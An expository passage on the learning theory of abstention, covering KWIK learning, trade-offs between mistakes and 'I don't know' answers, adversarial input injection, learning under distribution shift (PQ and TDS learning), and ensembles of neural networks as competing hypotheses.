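Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly crosses a road network. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of its three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. On its first trip it takes the middle route, which costs 13, and learns that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Giving every feature a weight of 1 fits these data perfectly and implies that the top route costs 14. An agent that trusted this fit would always take the middle route, even though the top route actually costs 12.

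A KWIK learner checks whether the data determine each road's cost. One road the agent has never used has features (0, 1, 1), which is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. No combination of the observed roads gives (0, 0, 1), a road on the top route, so the learner marks its cost as unknown (⊥). The agent then tries the top route and finds that it has a lower cost. The KWIK framework detects uncertainty but doesn't specify how the agent should respond to it. Here the agent responds by exploring, which is sensible for roads but would be dangerous for the coffee robot and its vase.

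For a finite class with exact labels, Li and colleagues use the version-space method, which they call the enumeration algorithm. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, and the true one always remains, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. The 19 abstentions among 20 thresholds reach this limit. They give the example of a bar with n regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are more than a million possible groups of drinkers but only 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner can therefore predict whether any group will have a fight after abstaining at most 379 times.

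Noise lengthens the game because a single observation can no longer rule out a hypothesis. Suppose the learner must estimate the probability that a bent coin lands heads. It outputs ⊥ until it has seen (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses, then reports the proportion of heads. To be within 0.1 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, it needs 185 tosses. If the coin turns out to be fair, the learner answers "one half" from then on instead of ⊥. KWIK therefore separates chance in the outcome, which is part of the answer, from ignorance of the right hypothesis, which produces ⊥, whereas a single probability combines the two.

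When labels are noisy, a learner with several competing hypotheses outputs ⊥ ("I don't know") whenever their predictions are too far apart. It adds up each hypothesis's squared errors in those rounds and drops the worse hypotheses once the totals differ enough. For k hypotheses, the number of ⊥ outputs grows roughly as (k/ε²) ln(k/δ).

### Which classes a learner can learn this way

| What the learner has to predict | Labels | ⊥s needed in the worst case |
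|---|---|---|
| Any rule from a finite class H | Exact | At most \|H\| − 1 |
| Distance from an unknown point on a map | Exact | At most 3 |
| A weighted sum of d features | Exact | At most d |
| The chance that a coin lands heads | Noisy | At most (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) |
| A weighted sum of d features | Noisy | At most about d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms |
| Whether an input has all of certain features, out of n | Exact | May grow as fast as 2^(n/2) |

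Learners for simple classes can also be combined. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the true rule is either a straight line or the distance from an unknown point on a number line. The learner has seen that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4. If the rule is a distance, the point must be 4, and if it is a line, it must be y = x/3 + 4/3. Each sub-learner therefore has only one rule left and can make a prediction on its own, but for the input 1 the distance rule predicts 3 and the line predicts 5/3. Because the predictions disagree, the combined learner outputs ⊥ and then learns which kind of rule is right.

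In the last row of the table, which is the discouraging one, an input gets a "yes" only if it has every feature on some unknown list. With n features, a learner that can guess may say "no" whenever it is unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes, which is 41 for 40 features. For the same 40 features, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2²⁰ abstentions, about a million, because it can receive long runs of "no", each of which gives it very little information.

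A KWIK learner cannot learn a threshold that can be any real number, because the adversary can always choose another input between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so the abstentions never end. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out more generally, in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, that KWIK error bounds can be as large as the set of possible inputs.

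Large neural networks are richer than any class in the table. They can fit almost any labelling of their training data, so for nearly any new input, some settings of the weights that fit the data output "yes" and others output "no". A learner that kept every such setting would abstain on almost everything it had not seen. MIRI's 2016 talk listed the restriction to very simple classes among the framework's main problems, alongside realizability. A usable method for neural networks has to leave out most of the hypotheses that fit the data, and the excluded hypotheses can no longer cause it to abstain.

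### Trading mistakes for abstentions

KWIK permits no mistakes in a successful run, and allowing even one can greatly reduce how often a learner must abstain. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider rules that say "yes" to exactly one input, like a lock that opens for one combination. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 combinations. A learner that may make no mistakes must say "I don't know" to each new combination until it has seen the right one or eliminated all the others, which can take 1,048,575 abstentions. A learner that may make one mistake can say "no" to every combination until it is wrong, and then it knows the right one.

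For a general finite class H, a learner permitted one mistake can abstain whenever the minority in its version space contains at least √|H| hypotheses, and otherwise answer with the majority. Each abstention before the first mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times in this phase. A mistake means that the true rule was in the minority, so fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain. From then on the learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and it abstains fewer than √|H| more times. The total is at most 2√|H| abstentions, and Sayedi and colleagues reduce this bound to about √(2|H|) by adjusting the cut-off as the version space shrinks.

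With k permitted mistakes, their bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For a class of one million hypotheses, the figures are as follows.

| Permitted mistakes | Abstentions in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | About 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | About 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

The last row is simple majority voting, since halving a million 19 times leaves a single hypothesis. Almost all of the reduction in abstentions comes from the first few mistakes. For the 20 thresholds, the rule with a fixed cut-off of √20 makes at most five abstentions and one mistake, compared with 19 abstentions for the learner that never errs.

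Sayedi and colleagues noticed that this is a version of an old puzzle, in which someone with two identical eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, the only safe method is to go up one floor at a time. A second egg lets them skip floors until the first breaks and then check the skipped ones in order, which reduces the number of drops from about n to about √(2n) for a building with n floors.

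These strategies require counting hypotheses, which is impractical for large classes, but Sayedi and colleagues also found fast methods for particular problems. In one, a learner must predict whether an alarm will sound, which happens when any switch in an unknown group is on. If there are n switches in total, a learner that never abstains can be forced to make n mistakes. Their learner answers "yes" if at least two switches it is unsure about are on, and "I don't know" if exactly one is. Each mistake shows whether at least two more switches affect the alarm, and each abstention shows this for one, so a learner that makes M mistakes can abstain at most n − 2M times. With 100 switches, it makes at most 50 mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions total at most 100.

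Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, worked out the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any class with yes-or-no answers. Li and colleagues had left open whether any single quantity could measure how hard a class is to learn under KWIK. Zhang and Chaudhuri's quantity gives the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that a learner that doesn't choose at random can guarantee for each number of permitted mistakes. KWIK with yes-or-no answers is the case where no mistakes are permitted. For each input, the best strategy is to work out the worst that could follow from saying "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and pick the option with the mildest worst case. For 20 thresholds with one permitted mistake, the smallest guaranteed total is five, one fewer than the fixed cut-off achieves.

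Permitting a learner to make even one mistake is a bad idea when a single error can be catastrophic. The learner errs when a large majority of its hypotheses agree but the true rule is among the few that disagree. If most of the coffee robot's remaining hypotheses allow it to knock the vase over, its one permitted mistake may well be breaking the vase. Permitting mistakes suits problems in which every mistake does about the same small amount of harm.

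### When abstentions become rare

Bounds that grow with the number of hypotheses can be far too pessimistic. If the inputs arrive at random, a million thresholds are hardly more difficult to learn than 20, because the examples quickly narrow the range around the true threshold from both sides. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) defined the star number, which captures this difference.

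The star number s is the largest number of inputs x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a central hypothesis h₀ and, for each xᵢ, another hypothesis that differs from h₀ only on xᵢ among these inputs. It measures how many separate exceptions the class allows. If s is large, a learner may need to see many labels individually, because the labels of all the other inputs would not determine the missing one.

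For thresholds, s is 2. Moving h₀'s threshold slightly up or down can change the answer for just one of the two nearest inputs, but changing the answer for a more distant input also changes it for the nearer one on that side. For intervals, where the answer is "yes" between two end points and "no" elsewhere, s is infinite, because h₀ can be an interval that misses every input in the set, and each input has a tiny interval that contains it and no other input in the set. The same construction makes s infinite for rectangles and straight-line separators. If intervals on a line of length 1 must be at least w wide, s is between about 2/w and 2/w + 2, so for a minimum width of 0.1 it is between 20 and 22.

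The star number s limits how often a learner abstains. Given m + 1 random inputs from one source, call an input pivotal if the labels of the other m do not determine its label. For each pivotal input, some hypothesis agrees with the true rule on all the other inputs but differs from it on that one. The pivotal inputs therefore form a star around the true rule, so there are at most s of them. Each of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is pivotal is at most s/(m + 1). A learner with the first m labelled examples abstains on the last input when it is pivotal, so its average chance of abstaining has the same bound.

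After 999 examples, a threshold learner therefore abstains on at most 0.2 per cent of new inputs on average, and a learner of intervals at least 0.1 wide abstains on at most 2.2 per cent. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved the stronger result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement region has probability at most a constant times (s + ln(1/δ))/m. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves this limit.

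All of these limits on how often the learner abstains assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. The proof that its answers are correct does not rely on that assumption, so a version-space learner moved to a new setting still gives no wrong answers, but it may abstain on most of the inputs there.

An infinite star number doesn't always mean endless abstention, because it describes the worst source of inputs. For a particular source, researchers use the disagreement coefficient. They take all the hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction r of inputs, and measure the fraction of inputs on which at least one of them differs from it. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that second fraction to r. For thresholds it is at most 2, because moving the threshold up or down by r affects at most 2r of the inputs in total. *A Compression Technique for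 Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) cites a result for flat separators through the centre of a sphere, with inputs spread evenly over its surface. In k dimensions the coefficient is within a factor of 4 of the smaller of π√k and 1/r₀, where r₀ is the smallest r under consideration. In 100 dimensions π√k is about 31, although the star number of separators in general is infinite.

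Wiener and colleagues measure the same thing by finding the smallest subset of the examples that gives the learner the same version space. If a threshold learner has seen 3, 12, 30, 50 and 71, and the label changes between 30 and 50, only those two examples matter. Abstentions become rare when this subset is small. Its largest size over all training data is again the star number.

### Asking for the labels that matter

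A learner can also use the disagreement region to decide which labels to request. An active learning algorithm from 1994, known as CAL after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, goes through unlabelled inputs one at a time. If an input lies in the disagreement region, CAL requests its label and removes the hypotheses that predicted a different one. Otherwise, the remaining hypotheses agree on the label, so CAL doesn't request it. Wiener and colleagues point out that CAL always has the same version space as a learner that requests every label.

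CAL requests a label exactly where a cautious learner would abstain, so the limit on abstentions also limits the number of labels. For thresholds, the chance of requesting the label of the t-th input is at most 2/t, which adds up to at most about 14 labels on average over 1,000 inputs. For intervals, the savings can disappear. Hanneke and Yang show that in the worst case, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε is at least proportional to the smaller of s and 1/ε. If a short interval could be anywhere, the learner has to keep requesting labels until it happens to pick an input inside the interval.

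Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, proved that these connections also hold with noisy labels. Their learner can't discard a hypothesis for a single error, so it keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest and abstains where they disagree. With high probability, its answers all match those of the best hypothesis in the class, which may sometimes be wrong. Allowing for the errors that even the best hypothesis makes, they show that the learner's abstentions fall quickly exactly when the disagreement coefficient stays small, which is also exactly when disagreement-based active learning needs far fewer labels than ordinary learning.

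Most version spaces are too large to search completely, so query by committee picks a few hypotheses at random from those that fit the data and requests a label when they disagree. In the example with 20 thresholds, two random members disagree about 40 half of the time, since half of the hypotheses predict "yes" there. They disagree about 31 only 9.5 per cent of the time, because just one hypothesis in 20 predicts "yes". This helps in choosing questions, since a label for 40 is more informative than one for 31, but it makes the method less useful for deciding when to abstain. Even a committee of ten will agree about 31 roughly 60 per cent of the time, although the data are consistent with either answer.

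## Is saying "I don't know" ever strictly necessary for reliability?

Saying "I don't know" is strictly necessary for some classes of rules and some sources of inputs. If even one mistake is too many, two hypotheses that disagree about an input are enough to make it necessary, as in the example of the coffee robot and the vase. For some infinite classes, a learner that must always answer can keep making mistakes at the same rate for ever, while one that may abstain makes none.

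### A learner that must always answer

Take thresholds again, but let the threshold θ be any real number between 0 and 1. The right answer is "yes" from θ upwards and "no" below it. An adversary chooses the inputs but has to label them truthfully. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) gives a simple strategy for the adversary:

1. It shows the learner 0 with the label "no" and 1 with the label "yes".
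2. It asks about the midpoint of the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes".
3. After the learner answers, it tosses a fair coin to decide the label.
4. The label halves the gap, and the adversary returns to step 2.

Some threshold always fits all the labels so far. No learner can predict a fair coin, so on average half of its answers about midpoints are wrong, or about 500 in 1,000 rounds. The adversary could also pick θ at random before the game starts instead of making up the rule as it goes along, since θ would then be equally likely to lie on either side of each midpoint.

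The version-space learner, which answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, makes no mistakes here. But it abstains on every midpoint, and so would a learner that said "I don't know" to everything. To distinguish the two, Goel and colleagues draw ordinary inputs independently from one fixed distribution and let the adversary insert as many others as it likes. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted, but it sees the correct label after every round. All its mistakes count, but its abstentions count only on ordinary inputs.

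On these terms the version-space learner for thresholds still makes no mistakes, and it abstains on at most about 2 log T ordinary inputs in T rounds. This is because the chance that the nth ordinary input falls inside the gap is at most 2/n, as with CAL's label requests. Inserted inputs don't raise this chance, because their labels are correct and can only narrow the gap. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected some inaccuracies in the original arguments and extended the threshold result to labels that are sometimes wrong at random.

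The separation does not hold for every class. According to Goel and colleagues, an adversary can keep a learner erring at a constant rate exactly when the class contains threshold problems of unlimited size. If a computer stores θ as a 64-bit number, for example, there are at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds, so a learner that follows the majority makes at most 64 mistakes. That could still be far too many for a system whose mistakes are very harmful.

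The adversary also relies on the learner not knowing the inputs in advance. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) studies learners that must always answer but see the full list of n inputs, without labels, before the game. It proves that the smallest number of mistakes such a learner can guarantee equals n, grows like log n or stays below a constant, depending on the class. For thresholds it grows like log n. A list of 1,000 inputs has only 1,001 places where the threshold could fall, so a learner that always predicts the label implied by most of the remaining places makes at most nine mistakes.

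### Guessing early and abstaining late

Requiring a learner never to make a mistake can be too strict, even if it may abstain. When learning an interval, for example, the version-space learner abstains on every new input until it has seen a "yes". Goel and colleagues suggest answering "no" whenever the nearest known inputs on both sides are "no". This learner can be wrong only once, because its mistake shows where the interval is. After that, it abstains only near the interval's two ends.

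To extend this to other classes, Goel and colleagues use the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and infinite for the richest classes. If d is finite and all inputs are ordinary, a learner that always answers can learn the class well. They proved that a learner that may abstain can also do so with any number of inserted inputs, if it knows the distribution of the ordinary ones. It makes at most about d² log T mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most 6d ordinary inputs.

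Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both figures. Their learner keeps a score for the ambiguity left in its version space V:

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V).

Here ρ_k(V) is the probability that the hypotheses in V can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible combination, and β is a number the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner calculates what Θ would be after a "yes" and after a "no". If both values exceed three-quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave Θ higher.

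If that answer is wrong, the score falls by at least a quarter. The score starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, so the learner can make at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues also show that the learner abstains on an ordinary input with probability at most 2/β. If β = T, the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most two over the whole game. For intervals and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 96 mistakes, even if the adversary inserts nearly all the inputs.

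With thresholds and ordinary inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ₁(V) is the width of the gap. If T is 1,000, the learner answers midpoint questions until the gap is narrower than 1/1,000, which takes about ten wrong guesses, and then it abstains. It guesses at first because a mistake would teach it a lot about where the threshold is. Once the gap is that narrow, only inserted inputs are likely to fall in it, so the learner will hardly ever abstain on an ordinary one.

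### When the learner does not know what is ordinary

The learner usually doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs, and it can't simply estimate it from past examples, because the adversary may have inserted some of them. Suppose the learner estimates how often ordinary inputs are ambiguous by removing each past example in turn and checking whether the others still determine its label. The adversary can push this estimate towards zero by inserting many copies of one example, since the remaining copies still determine the label of any copy that is removed. The estimate then falls even though the ordinary inputs have not changed.

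Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this ignorance unavoidably worsens the learner's performance. Their proof uses a tree with a hidden path from its root to a leaf. The label is "yes" on the path and "no" everywhere else, and the VC dimension of this class is only 1. Suppose the game has 10,000 rounds, divided into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from about 100 children of one node on the path, and only one of those children is "yes". One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserted the inputs in all the other blocks.

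Until the "yes" child turns up, answering "no" about an unseen child has about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. Abstaining has a similar risk, because there is a 1 in 100 chance that this is the ordinary block. The learner faces this choice in a constant fraction of the rounds, so it should expect errors on the order of 100 whatever it does. In general, the total number of mistakes and abstentions on ordinary inputs grows at least as fast as √T, whereas a learner that knows the distribution can keep it to about log T.

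*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d when the distribution is unknown, with errors over T rounds growing roughly like T^(3/4). Later that year, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, this cuts the errors over a million rounds with d = 1 from about 32,000 to 1,000. The later learner counts the sets of past examples whose labels remain open, instead of calculating the share of all examples that these sets make up, so inserted copies do not distort the result.

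All of these results assume that the true rule is in the class and that every label is correct, but their other assumptions differ.

| Distribution of ordinary inputs | The adversary's inserted inputs | Classes covered | Mistakes | Expected abstentions on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | May depend on the game so far | Any with finite VC dimension d | At most about 3.5d ln(1 + T) | At most 2 |
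| Unknown | Fixed before the game | Any with finite VC dimension d | About √(dT) | About √(dT) |
| Unknown | May depend on the game so far | Some with extra structure, such as linear classifiers | About √T, plus a term that grows with the number of features and log T | About √T, times such a term |

In the second row, the learner can also limit its mistakes to about T^α, for any α from 0 to 1, by accepting about dT^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary inputs. Yu and Blanchard asked whether a learner could handle every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown and the adversary adapts. The newer bounds for that case still need the extra structure.

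### Test inputs from an arbitrary source

Many systems learn once from a training set and then meet a large batch of new inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, defined a model for this called PQ learning, after the two distributions involved. The learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q. It outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. If f is the true rule, two numbers measure its performance:

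- The rejection rate on P is the probability that x ∉ S when x comes from P.
- The error rate on Q is the probability that x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x) when x comes from Q.

For any P, any Q and any f in the class, a PQ learner must keep the sum of these two rates below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The function f must be the same in training and testing, but P and Q need not be related.

Rejections are counted on P, even though the learner will be working on Q, because no learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on Q if the two have nothing in common. In that case, rejecting every test input may be the right thing to do. A learner can still guarantee that it will rarely reject familiar inputs, meaning those drawn from P. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between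 the probabilities they give to any set of inputs.

Abstention is necessary in this model. If P always produces the same input and Q always produces a different one, the training labels may give no information about the test label, and a learner forced to answer can do no better than guess at random. The learner also needs to see the unlabelled test inputs. If an imperfect classifier decides what to reject without them, an adversary can find an input that it accepts and gets wrong, then repeat that input thousands of times in the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar example without an adversary, in which a system was trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans. It might classify a single COVID scan as normal, but a large cluster of similar scans would be suspicious.

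Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a rule h that fits all the labelled examples, and begins by accepting every input.
2. It looks for another rule c in the class that also fits all the labelled examples but disagrees with h on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, it rejects every input on which they differ and returns to step 2.
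4. Otherwise it stops, and answers with h on whatever it still accepts.

The true rule f also fits the labelled examples, so it is one of the candidates for c. When Rejectron stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test set, so h can be wrong about at most that fraction. Each pass through step 3 removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε passes. Rejectron never rejects a training example, because h and c agree on all of them. With so few passes and a finite VC dimension, the accepted set is simple enough that it will also contain most new inputs from P.

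Suppose the class consists of whole-number thresholds, the training data place the threshold between 31 and 50, and h has its threshold at 50. If 300 of 1,000 test inputs lie between 31 and 49, the rule with its threshold at 31 classifies all 300 differently from h, so Rejectron rejects that range. If only five test inputs lie there and ε is 1 per cent, Rejectron answers all of them and makes at most five mistakes. The version-space learner would abstain on those inputs in both cases. Rejectron tolerates ambiguities that affect few test inputs, which is how it can learn intervals and other classes on which the version-space learner may abstain almost everywhere.

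Step 2 can be done without listing the rules. Rejectron makes an artificial training set with n + 1 copies of each labelled example, and adds each accepted test input once with the opposite of h's answer. Any procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on this set will find one that fits the labelled examples as well as possible and, among such rules, disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.

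Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and the error rate on Q at most 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, with 100,000 labelled examples and 100,000 test inputs, this guarantees with 95 per cent confidence at most 4.5 per cent rejections and 8.9 per cent errors. With ten million of each, the limits fall to about 0.5 and 1 per cent. They also proved that for every d there is a class on which no learner can get the sum of the two rates below a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled test inputs it has. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as many labelled examples, whereas twice as many are roughly enough when the test inputs come from P.

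A small experiment with handwritten letters shows the benefit of using the test inputs as well as the training data. The researchers trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and made two test sets, each half ordinary letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, they took one misclassified image of each letter and repeated it 3,000 times with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing method that uses only the training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8 per cent on the set with capitals but failed on the repeated images. A simple version of the new approach worked on both sets. It trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejected those that were clearly from the test set.

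### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron needs few examples but may need far too much computing time, because finding the rule with the fewest errors is intractable even for some simple classes. This led to a model with weaker requirements. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), a TDS learner either accepts the whole test set or rejects all of it. If it accepts, it must output a rule with an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution. It must accept when the training and test distributions are the same, but it may reject when they differ at all, even harmlessly.

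If 2 per cent of a hospital's scans showed a new disease, a PQ learner could set those scans aside and classify the rest, while a TDS learner might reject the whole batch. A PQ learner can easily serve as a TDS learner by rejecting the whole batch if it would reject more than a few of the test inputs.

Surprisingly, the reverse also holds. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed how to turn any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution into an efficient PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts the test set, the PQ learner can accept every input. If the TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished a sample of m test inputs from a sample of m training inputs. If we replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, the chance of rejection goes from low to high over m replacements,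 so at least one replacement must raise it by an amount on the order of 1/m. This gives a weak test of whether a single input came from P or from Q.

Klivans and colleagues use such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and they run the TDS learner again in each region until every one falls into one of these groups:

| Region | What the PQ learner does there |
|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Answers with the TDS learner's rule |
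| Test inputs are far more common than training inputs | Abstains, which rejects very few inputs from P |
| Training inputs are far more common than test inputs | Gives any answer, since few test inputs fall there |

The equivalence also means that if a learning problem is computationally hard in one model, it is also hard in the other. Halfspaces are rules that separate two kinds of points with a flat boundary. PQ learning them for every training distribution, for example, is at least as hard as a long-standing problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. The same is therefore true of TDS learning, even though a TDS learner may refuse the whole test set. Klivans and colleagues found that the learner can avoid this difficulty for halfspaces if, before it sees the test set, it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

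Another way around the difficulty is to assume more about the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this distribution is known and that simple polynomials rarely take extreme values on it, as is true of the bell-shaped normal distribution. It also assumes that each rule in the class lies between two simple polynomials that are close together on average. The test distribution can be anything.

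Their algorithm first learns a rule f̂ from the training data. It then looks for a polynomial p whose average over the inputs that f̂ labels "yes" is much larger on the test set than on the training set. If it finds one, test inputs must be heavily over-represented above some value of p, so it rejects the "yes" inputs above that value. It does the same for the "no" inputs and repeats until it finds no such polynomial. Each step removes a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, so the rejection rate on P stays low.

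The filter acts only when part of the test set is over-represented by a large factor relative to the training data, because test inputs can be distributed differently from the training data and still be familiar. If training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and test inputs from 0 to 1, for example, all the test inputs are familiar, and a good learner should accept nearly all of them.

This gave much faster PQ learning for several classes. One consists of rules that output "yes" if all the conditions on any of s lists hold, where the inputs are strings of d random bits. Learning time fell from roughly d^√s to d^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponents. That is close to the time needed without any shift, so for these rules the option to abstain protects against an arbitrary test distribution with little extra computation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends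 PQ learning to agents that act over many steps.

### What "necessary" means here

These theorems show that abstention is necessary for a particular class of hypotheses when the inputs can come from the worst possible source and the learner must make almost no errors. Changing any of these conditions can make abstention unnecessary, as happens when the class of thresholds is finite, so the theorems do not show that every reliable system has to say "I don't know".

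Limiting the source of the inputs has a similar effect. In smoothed online learning, the adversary doesn't pick each input directly but picks a distribution to draw it from, whose density can be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024) explains that σ = 1 means all inputs come from the base distribution, while σ = 0 lets the adversary choose anything. The halving strategy soon fails under this limit. If the base distribution is uniform from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, an input lands in a gap of width 1/1,000 at most 1 per cent of the time, so the adversary can present difficult inputs less and less often as the gap narrows.

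In this model, a learner that always answers can learn every class of finite VC dimension, as *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes when comparing the model with learning by abstention. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) shows that over T rounds, with VC dimension d and smoothness parameter σ, the learner makes at most √(T × d × log(T/σ)) more mistakes than the best rule in the class. For thresholds with σ = 0.1, that is about 4,000 in a million rounds. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) found that this limit hardly changes if the adversary adapts to the learner.

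The number of mistakes rises as the limit on the adversary loosens. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) proved a minimum for learners that must always answer and do not know the base distribution. For thresholds and a million rounds, it gives these figures:

| σ | Expected mistakes that no such learner can avoid |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 829 |
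| 0.0001 | 8,333 |
| 0.000001 | 41,667 |

Even at σ = 0.5 the figure isn't zero, so limiting the shift helps only if some mistakes are acceptable.

How many abstentions are acceptable depends on how the penalty for abstaining compares with the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a mistake has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of c. Tossing a coin between two answers gives an average penalty of one-half, so abstaining is no better than guessing if c is one-half. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) points out that if c is zero, the best policy is to abstain on everything. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) analyses the values in between for a learner that follows the advice of N experts over T rounds, where every expert may sometimes be wrong. The learner's loss beyond that of the best expert grows like the smaller of log N/(1 − 2c) and √(T log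 N). With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, this is about 14 when c is 0.25 and 345 when c is 0.49. At 0.4999 it reaches about 2,600, and abstention no longer helps.

If the total variation distance between P and Q is 1 per cent, a learner that answers everything has an error rate on Q at most 1 percentage point higher than on P, so the shift could cause up to 10,000 extra mistakes over a million inputs. Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that, for a learner that may abstain and sees the unlabelled test inputs, the extra loss from the shift is at most c times that distance. If a mistake does 10,000 times as much harm as asking a human, c is 1/10,000, and the extra loss over the same million inputs is at most the equivalent of one mistake.

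## How are neural networks made to hold competing hypotheses?

A learner needs more than one hypothesis to be able to abstain where they disagree. Ordinary training gives a neural network a single setting of its weights, and therefore a single rule. Many other settings fit the same examples, but nobody can list them because a large network has millions or billions of weights.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) start from the set of all rules whose average loss on the training distribution is below a small threshold. More data of the same kind can't separate these rules, so the researchers collect unlabelled examples of the cases the network will be used on, and treat two rules as the same if both give the same answer to every example. With 20 unlabelled pictures and two possible answers for each, there are at most 2²⁰ distinct rules, about a million, however many weight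 settings there are. That is still too many to train, so in practice they represent the full set with a few networks that give very different answers on the unlabelled pictures.

### Training several copies

The simplest way to get several hypotheses is to train the same network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this into a method for estimating uncertainty. All members of a deep ensemble learn from the full training set, and they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. The ensemble averages the members' probabilities,

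p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x),

where M is the number of members, five by default. If one member gives a picture a 99 per cent chance of showing a tank and another gives it 1 per cent, the average of the two is 50 per cent, although neither member is in any doubt. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles were less confident about kinds of input that were missing from the training data. Deep ensembles are still popular. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as widely regarded as the state of the art in practice, although M members take M times as long to train.

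The method works only if random differences lead the members to learn different rules, which doesn't always happen. The 100 copies of BERT disagreed about many sentences, but nearly all of them made the same mistake on passives.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied one reason a network may learn only one of several possible rules. They joined pairs of pictures so that every image in one class showed a handwritten 0 and a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 and a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. After training, they shuffled one half between images to see which half the network used. Shuffling the digits reduced its performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference. The network had learned the digits, which were the simpler feature, and ignored the vehicles. It stayed very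 confident even when the vehicle contradicted the digit.

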